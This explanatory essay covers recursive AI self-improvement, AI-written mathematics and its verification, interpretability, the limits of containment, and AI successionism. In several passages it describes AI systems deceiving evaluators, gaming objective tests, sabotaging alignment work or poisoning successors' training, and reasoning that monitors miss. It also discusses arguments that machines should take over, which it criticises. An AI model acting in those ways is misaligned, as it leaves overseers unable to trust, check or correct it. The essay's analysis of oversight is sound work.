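Yudkowsky treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues worked out the conditions in more detail in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold in seven years.

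Efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help to find further improvements. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by *E*%, counting all such effects and holding the number of researchers and chips fixed. If *E* stays constant, each doubling takes

*r* = 2^(1 − *E*)

times as long as the last. An *E* of about 1.5 gives the ratio of 0.7, and an *E* of about 0.74 gives 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues call growth with *E* above 1 a self-sustaining acceleration.

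Without help from AI, *E* is usually well below 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, researchers find the easier ideas first, and steady growth has required more and more researchers. AI therefore has to contribute enough to raise *E* to 1.

Chips may limit that contribution, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If AI agents proposed a hundred times as many ideas but the chips available for experiments only tripled, most ideas would have to wait. Revenue from better AI can pay for more chips, but building data centres takes time.

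Some experiments also have to be done one after another. If a training run takes two months and researchers need its result before they can plan the next, they can complete at most six rounds a year, however clever their AI assistants are. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion even after AI has automated research.

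Tasks that only people can do have a similar effect. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers. With 80% of the work done ten times as fast, the total speed rises by a factor of 3.6, and even instant work on that 80% could not raise it beyond 5. Anthropic has met this problem: according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

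Improvement can also stall after a spurt. Suppose training needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as in making existing code run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

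### Measurements inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rise is steep even if the ratings somewhat overstate Claude's role.

Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also assists with work that people lead, so the effect could be larger. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released with the model that same month, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

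Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its products and systems in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures how useful the code was. Anthropic also tested research judgement, which is more relevant, by comparing Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

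Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its best guess, made with low confidence, is that AI helped about as much as making the staff work 1.55 times as fast. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

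### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop would have to be. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their calculation has three parts:

- **Returns to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency.
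- **Returns to efficiency.** Past models suggest that raising efficiency by about 15% adds one point to the index.
- **Returns to ability.** Each extra point makes research more productive by some unknown amount.

The loop sustains itself if that unknown amount is more than 15%, because a one-point gain then leads to enough research to produce more than one further point.

To estimate the productivity gain per point, they spread the staff's figure of four times over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%. With Redwood's figure of 1.55, the same calculation gives about 3%. Gains of 15% per point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

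Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger. An average over 16 points can be much lower than the value for the latest ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers found the models much more useful than before. The threshold is also uncertain, and would rise to about 31% if researchers got only half as much efficiency from extra effort as the calculation assumes.

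### Measurements from outside

Outside measurements of ability show rapid progress but no clear sign that doubling times keep getting shorter. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen fairly steadily, by about 15 points a year. Under the relationship Cunningham and colleagues use, that corresponds to a roughly tenfold yearly increase in algorithmic efficiency and training compute combined. The index therefore rises steadily only because people keep adding chips and researchers, which a self-sustaining acceleration would not require.

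A single model can appear to break the trend because of a larger training run or a delayed release. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post from 2026, argues that Mythos Preview's score put Anthropic half a year ahead of its usual pace. But the overall frontier was close to its earlier trend after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time shortened, as Vinge's argument requires, but developers were also spending far more on training, so the shortening does not show that AI was the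 cause.

The measure has since become hard to interpret because METR does not have enough long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If two models both complete nearly all the tasks, their results cannot show how much longer a task the better one could complete.

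The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more direct objection in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This is stronger evidence than a flat result on an ordinary benchmark, because the loop needs AI that does actual research. But the results cover only one company's set of tasks, and a system that can't complete research projects alone can still speed up the people who do.

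The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others published a joint paper on the pace of AI development. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper says some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The forecast does not depend on an intelligence explosion, although automated projects of that length might help to start one. A steady trend would be enough. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or five doublings from 16 hours, which would take 20 months at the rate Anthropic gave in June 2026 of one doubling every four months.

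Clark estimated a chance of about 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that the rate of growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. These forecasts concern different events, since a system could build its successor without tripling that rate.

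Outsiders may struggle to tell which forecast is coming true. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

### How self-design differs from evolution

Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI system that designs its successor can change nearly everything at once, and in a particular direction. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris therefore replaces mutation with a branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might propose. People control each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power to give its descendants, but they don't control which successors it proposes.

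Selection still operates on this tree. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) even includes it in the definition of "recursive self-design", which requires that feedback on a task influence which descendants people or programs keep. But the supply of variants changes, with surprising effects.

When AI systems design their successors, average fitness need not rise. If each program proposes only one successor, and that successor is worse than the program itself, the line gets steadily worse because there is no better successor to select. Long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants design further descendants. Suppose one line triples in its first generation and then grows by 10% per generation, while a rival grows by 50% every generation. The first line is larger for three generations, but by the fourth the rival has grown to 5.1 times its starting size and the first line to only 4.0.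 A test of current performance during the first three generations would therefore favour the line that later falls behind.

Harris shows that fitness rises to the highest level within reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of unchanged copies. Successful designs can then persist instead of disappearing in the next redesign. But high fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, both ability and deception spread in the model.

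Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would help against flattery and false assurances, but systems can game objective tests too, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment to how people behave, both of which a deceptive system might use.

Lo and Zhao put figures on the difference in speed. In their example, each individual takes one of two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members taking each action matches that action's chance of success. The chance for one action then shifts from 40% to 60%, and only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. They count how many generations the population needs to recover 99% of the growth it loses by being badly adapted:

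- **Darwinian evolution** takes about 145 generations, because the few well-adapted individuals have to outgrow everyone else.
- **Lamarckian evolution** takes about 22. Every generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap by learning and passes on the improvement.
- **Agent-directed evolution** takes about 6. Each generation also designs a variant of itself that closes up to half of the gap before learning begins.

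Designing five variants and keeping the best reduces the last figure to 4.1 generations, and designing twenty reduces it to 3.7. The gains shrink because no variant can close more than half of the gap. The comparison is biased towards redesign because the model assumes that every variant is an improvement, while many real changes make a system worse. The model also assumes that learning and search stay equally effective in every generation, so it does not include an intelligence explosion.

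Redesign is much less effective at correcting a mistaken goal. Suppose the best share is 60% but the evaluator rewards 70%. Agents get close to 70% in about six generations. The numbers of any agents that stayed at 60% then grow about 2.3% faster per generation, but if they start as one in 10,000, they need about 400 generations to become as numerous as the others. If the evaluator rewards 62%, their advantage is so small that this takes more than 10,000 generations. Selection eventually corrects the error because it depends on actual success instead of the evaluator's score, but by then developers would have replaced the systems many times.

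### When a review takes longer than a new version

People would have to catch such errors themselves, and the pace of new releases alone can make this harder. Suppose that a thorough safety review takes five months and a new version appears every two. By the time reviewers finish with the first version, the third is already in use. A single team would complete two reviews in ten months, just as the sixth version came out. Three teams taking turns could review every version, but each review would still end three months after the version it covered had been replaced.

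If each doubling takes less time than the last, a review process that keeps up today may soon fall behind. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the third takes about 5.9 months, which is already shorter than a six-month review.

Discovering a model's faults late matters more when each version helps build the next. If a model with a hidden fault helped choose its successor's training data, developers have to check the successor too, and then the model after that. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a blog post about a paper of the same name, warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of future models. Reviewers would then have to examine how a model was made as well as how it behaves.

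Developers could use AI to speed up the reviews. This would work best for faults that people can confirm once they are pointed out, such as a security hole in code. It would work less well for faults that the reviewing system shares, which are likely if both models come from the same lineage. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how far companies have automated AI research and whether people's ability to oversee it keeps up.

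Speed does not by itself take control away from people. If a developer waits for reviewers to finish before using each version, a five-month review means at least five months between versions. Under Amdahl's law, the review becomes another task that limits how fast the whole process can go. People lose this protection if developers shorten or skip the review, which is tempting when a rival does not wait. Proposals for agreed pauses between models are meant to reduce that temptation.

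## AI-written mathematics and the limits of human understanding

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Mathematicians now have a backlog to review, as do the people who review new AI models. Mathematics is a good test of whether machines can exceed human understanding, because mathematicians can sometimes establish that a proof is correct before anyone can follow it.

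### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids and carries a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did less of the work by itself than it seemed to.

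The October manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took roughly as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, but we can't work out a success rate from these figures because the company published only the results it considered significant and did not identify the problems the model failed to solve.

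Some of the claims are easy to state. Suppose you want to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one centimetre apart have the same colour. Seven colours are enough, and since 2018 mathematicians have known that four are not. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of selected results, includes a claimed proof that five are not enough either.

Another manuscript claims a faster way to multiply square matrices, which are tables of numbers. With the school method, doubling the width of two large tables multiplies the work by 8. The best earlier method reduced this to about 5.2, and the new one would reduce it to about 4.8. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

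The most celebrated claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which would tell mathematicians how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis implies that a certain function has no zeros with real part above 1/2. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model produced a claimed proof of this for real parts above 7/8. A correct proof would be a major advance, though it would not settle the hypothesis.

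### How a computer checks a proof

Experts cannot always check a long proof by hand. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and after years of work the referees could not certify all of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check it.

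OpenAI used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. On paper, the proof that two even numbers have an even sum takes one line: 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). In Lean, the author must also define "even" and justify the rearrangement by a rule that Lean already accepts. Lean treats each statement as a type, which describes what a program must produce, and each proof as a program of that type. A small core program, the kernel, checks that the proof matches the statement. A reader who trusts the kernel can accept the proof without trusting the author or following the argument.

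The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about all whole numbers above 2, but accidentally writes a definition that no number satisfies. Lean will accept the proof, because any claim is true of every member of an empty set. GenProg's empty list counted as sorted for the same reason. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) also advises readers to look for added axioms, which are assumptions the author tells Lean to accept without proof.

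In August, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. For the October release, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted Lean proofs for 127 of the 372 solved problems, or about a third. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at 42% of the main results. The share may have risen because OpenAI had promised to add more proofs, but the two counts may not measure quite the same thing.

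### What mathematicians have found

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts.

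Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

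Even when a paper comes with a Lean proof, readers can be unsure which argument has been checked. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on Navier–Stokes with the Lean proof published alongside it and found that the two did not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who studied the paper to learn why the Lean proof works would therefore have been studying a different argument.

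On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a result on another prize problem, about the theory physicists use to describe the forces between particles. It gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. At ten pages a day, one reader would need about 115 working days to read it once.

### Checking and understanding

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but the calculation doesn't show how someone might have found the factors. A person who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and therefore (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), understands why it factorises and can use the same trick on 9,991.

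A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but mathematicians mostly want to understand why. In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. Twenty-eight Fields medalists had already warned in an open letter, also signed by more than 8,000 colleagues, that using open problems to test AI could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding.

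In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians who advised OpenAI, describes a long-standing norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it and take responsibility for it. A person who prompts an AI system may be unable to do any of these. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that experts guide the libraries on which formal proofs depend. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

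None of this shows that the proofs are permanently beyond human understanding. Experts have had only weeks to read them, and bad writing can make a simple idea incomprehensible. OpenAI has promised better exposition and will fund workshops on the major results. If specialists still could not explain a checked proof after several years and a serious attempt to rewrite it, that would be much stronger evidence of a limit.

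The manuscripts have not caused anyone to lose control of AI either. A theorem does nothing by itself, and mathematicians who don't understand it can ignore it. The danger begins when people act on something they cannot assess, for example by installing software based on an AI system's claim that it is secure.

### Where no checker exists

Lean works because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. No comparable standard exists for long-term plans or policy advice. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system to design a pension system for the next thirty years. Officials can check the arithmetic, the legal references and the historical data. No program can confirm that the plan will make people better off, because that depends on future births, wages and elections, and on how much the young ought to pay for the old. The country will also follow only one plan, so officials will never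 see how the others would have turned out.

A good track record could justify some trust, but establishing one takes many results. If one adviser's plans succeed 70% of the time and another's 60%, a statistician would need about 350 results from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers can collect that many results on programming tasks in an afternoon, but a government could never collect that many on thirty-year plans.

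Officials could ask a second AI system for its opinion, though it might share the first one's faults. They could also try the plan in one region or break it into reversible steps. These precautions preserve control without full understanding, but they give up some of the speed and ambition that made the advice attractive. Conitzer's ants faced the same choice when deciding whether to allow help they could not evaluate.

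### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can recover some of what a superhuman system has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen lines of play from worse ones it had evaluated. Each pattern was a candidate concept, such as a way of giving up material for a lasting advantage. The researchers kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

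Four leading grandmasters first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first ones.

This is encouraging because the grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without anyone putting them into words. But four people are a very small sample, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice. The first filter also removed concepts that were hard to teach, so the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn.

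Evidence from Go covers many more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Players made better decisions and tried more new moves after AI programs began to beat the best humans. The improvement was not confined to memorised moves, which players can copy without understanding. Learning is easier in board games than in most fields, because the rules are fixed and a program can judge any position on request.

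### Reading a model's internal states

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. They had to look inside the model to find out that this explanation was a poor guide to what it had done.

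The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, tracing how the model processed a few dozen words could take hours. Wes Gurnee, one of the researchers, published a further paper on models' internal states with colleagues in July 2026. This progress is evidence against the claim that neural networks are permanently opaque, but explaining how a model does one sum falls far short of predicting what it will do when it runs a company's computers for a week.

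Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a simpler source of evidence, since a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that such reasoning had become harder to monitor in its newest model. Interpretability research may therefore be improving while this easier method of oversight gets worse.

A model's written reasoning has never been a complete record of how it reaches an answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Written reasoning can still reveal a great deal on difficult tasks, where a model may have to write down intermediate steps to succeed. But a monitor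 that finds nothing suspicious may have missed something the model did not write down.

### The halting problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that complete oversight is impossible in principle. They base their argument on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

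Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour, then ran forever if the prediction was "stops" and stopped if it was "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

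1. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly whether a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* that is harmless in itself, and write a new program that runs *T* and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker would therefore reveal whether *T* stops, which no program can always do. So no such checker can exist.

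The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that handles every possible program, never makes a mistake and always gives an answer. People do not have to run every possible program, so a checker can approve only those it can prove safe and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. The Linux operating system does something like this with small programs that users want to run in its core.

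Developers can also write a program to be verifiable. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system do what their specification requires.

Limits on time and memory matter too. If a program must stop after a million steps, the halting problem disappears, and someone could in principle run it in a simulation to see what it does. This may not be practical, because a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no simulation can include everything a program might affect in the real world.

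Large neural networks are much harder to verify than seL4. They have billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand, and nobody has defined "harm" precisely enough for a proof to use. These obstacles are serious but practical, and the halting problem does not cause them or show that they are permanent. The theorem is a reason to restrict which programs people run and what those programs can access, but not a reason to give up on control.

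### Yampolskiy's broader claim

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a more general case in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). He argues that a complete explanation of a very complex system would be as complex as the system, so people could not follow it, and that a simpler explanation would leave out something that might matter. He also argues that people cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, because if they could, they would be able to make the same decisions themselves.

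Both points are true of complete explanations and exact predictions, but people often manage without either. A chess player cannot predict the moves of a much stronger program, but can predict that it will win and that its bishops will stay on their own colour. Engineers likewise do not track every molecule in a bridge. An incomplete explanation is enough for control if it covers the behaviour that people need to prevent. It is difficult to know in advance which behaviour that is, especially if the system can come up with actions that nobody has considered.

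Yampolskiy also offers the paradox that an AI system ordered to disobey cannot comply without failing to comply. This shows that no system can obey every conceivable order, but a system that cannot carry out a contradictory order can still obey an order to stop.

Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car is a stronger argument. A car that follows orders literally might halt in the middle of a motorway when told to stop. A more sensible one would pull over at the first safe place, and one that guessed why its passenger wanted to stop might drive on to a service station. Another might decide where its passenger ought to go without being told. Each car is more helpful than the last but makes more of the decision itself. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both full control and the full benefit of a superior intelligence. That is plausible, but people could still accept less benefit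 and keep the power to stop the system.

### Harari's fear

The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries that people may survive but no longer understand the world. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as saying that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People would still see clouds, trees and cats, but they would be unable to understand finance, politics and science.

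Even now, no one person understands the whole of a modern economy, and most people could not explain how their pension fund or electricity grid works. But somebody usually understands each part, and other people can question that person, compare the answer with another expert's and dismiss those who turn out to be incompetent. Harari's world would be different because there might be parts that nobody understands.

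Finance has sometimes come close to that. In a 2009 speech, the Bank of England's Andrew Haldane estimated that an investor who wanted to understand one of the most complicated securities sold before the 2008 crisis would have had to read more than a billion pages. Many investors relied on credit ratings instead, and some of the top-rated securities failed. Governments could still intervene, but they had little choice but to rescue large banks because so much else depended on them. People may similarly come to depend on an AI system too much to switch it off, even if the switch works.

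The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 turned out better. American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading amplified heavy selling. An exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation. The pause worked before anyone understood the crash because people had decided in advance what size of disruption should trigger it. It would not have stopped a slow change that stayed below the threshold, which is closer to what Harari fears.

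## The proposal that machines should succeed humanity

Harari fears that people will lose control of the world because they can no longer understand it. Some technologists think people should give up control willingly. Geoffrey Hinton expects machines to gain control, telling a Toronto audience that "my guess is that they will take over", as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports. But he wants machines to care about people, and his forecast does not imply that they ought to rule. The ethical question is whether people would be entitled to govern an intelligence more capable than themselves, or obliged to give way to it.

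Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition of "AI successionists" from Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). By this definition, successionists regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. They think it wrong to restrain AI, or even to align it with human values, because it could become morally better than people. They would hand over the world to it even if humans then died out.

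### The advocates

Moravec put the idea affectionately in *Mind Children* (1988), describing future machines as the children of our minds. They would work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us. Parents often hope that their children will surpass them, but the comparison leaves out people's actual children, who would fade away too.

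Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk called *AI Succession* in Shanghai in 2023. He said of AI succeeding humanity that "we should not resist it" but "embrace it and prepare for it", according to *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), which counts him among AI's "collaborationists". According to Jack Clark's *Import AI 340* (2023), Sutton did not claim that machines would kill anyone, and he expected that careful planning could give humanity a "comfortable retirement".

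The charge that favouring humans is "speciesism" comes from an argument between Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. Musk, Page's opponent in the argument, has also told the story.

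Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement in technology circles that wants AI to advance without restraint. Its 2022 manifesto proposes following the "will of the universe", meaning a physical tendency towards civilisations that capture and use more energy, and states no special loyalty to biological life. Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile commentary, traces accelerationism to the philosopher Nick Land, who sees capitalism as a means of replacing humanity with artificial superintelligence. Most accelerationists today hold very different views from Land's, and many expect AI to make people richer.

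Dan Faggella's condition for succession is that the machine be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. Shapiro explains that Faggella values what he calls "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean roughly the spark of life. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists, including Faggella, explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but would still accept humanity's replacement. A machine would not meet Faggella's condition merely by outcompeting humans. Someone would have to establish that it was worthy before giving it power, which is a reason to go slowly.

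### Whether resistance is pointless

Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

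Sutton calls all four steps certain. If each had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. The first step is weaker than it looks, because countries can cooperate on one danger while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out almost all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Cooperating on AI would be harder, since those chemicals had affordable substitutes and the potential rewards of AI are far greater. Sutton also predicts that either AI or AI-augmented humans will succeed today's humanity, and many people would not regard the second outcome as a defeat.

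Even if succession were certain, people would still have a choice about when and how it happened. If machines had a 5% chance of taking over each year, people would have about an 8% chance of remaining in charge for 50 years. If resistance cut the yearly risk to 1%, that chance would rise to about 61%. Machines would take over eventually in both cases, but the average wait would be 100 years instead of 20, a difference of about three generations.

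Believing the outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who expected an AI to rule everyone permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no way to stop superintelligence and was helping to build it. If his colleagues all reason the same way, none of them will try to stop it.

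### From "selected" to "good"

Another argument holds that people should welcome machine successors because evolution favours them. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, answered this kind of reasoning in a lecture at Oxford, *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He accepted that moral feelings had evolved but pointed out that immoral ones had too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He also warned that "fittest" suggests "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic plants. In his view, society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process" of evolution rather than imitating it.

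The argument works only if whatever selection favours is good. Anyone who accepts this must also approve of male lions killing their rivals' cubs. Hendrycks similarly criticises technologists who welcome an AI successor, saying that many seem to confuse evolution with progress and goodness. He quotes Sutton's description of superhuman AI as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad", but if that description were true, nobody could recommend such AI as good.

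The manifesto of effective accelerationism appeals to energy as well as to selection. But the Sun gives off more energy in one second than humanity, at its present rate, uses in half a million years, and nobody thinks this makes the Sun admirable. The manifesto speaks of converting energy into "utility", but then utility is what matters, and whose utility still has to be specified. A commenter under *Alignment and succession* makes the related point that if a formula for value implies that a uniform cloud of gas is the best possible universe, one should doubt the formula.

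Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* defends the proposal more carefully. Evolution made us and gave us our sense of what is good. If evolution is not itself good, then our values are a cosmic accident, which the essay argues leads to despair. It proposes instead that we assume the process is good, including war and death, and submit to it. We would then have less to fear from AI, because the future would inherit whatever was valuable in us.

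A process without aims can still produce beings able to judge it. Our ability to do arithmetic evolved, but we don't check a sum by asking whether natural selection would favour the answer. The instruction to "submit" also doesn't help people decide what to do, because those who resist AI are products of the same process as those who build it.

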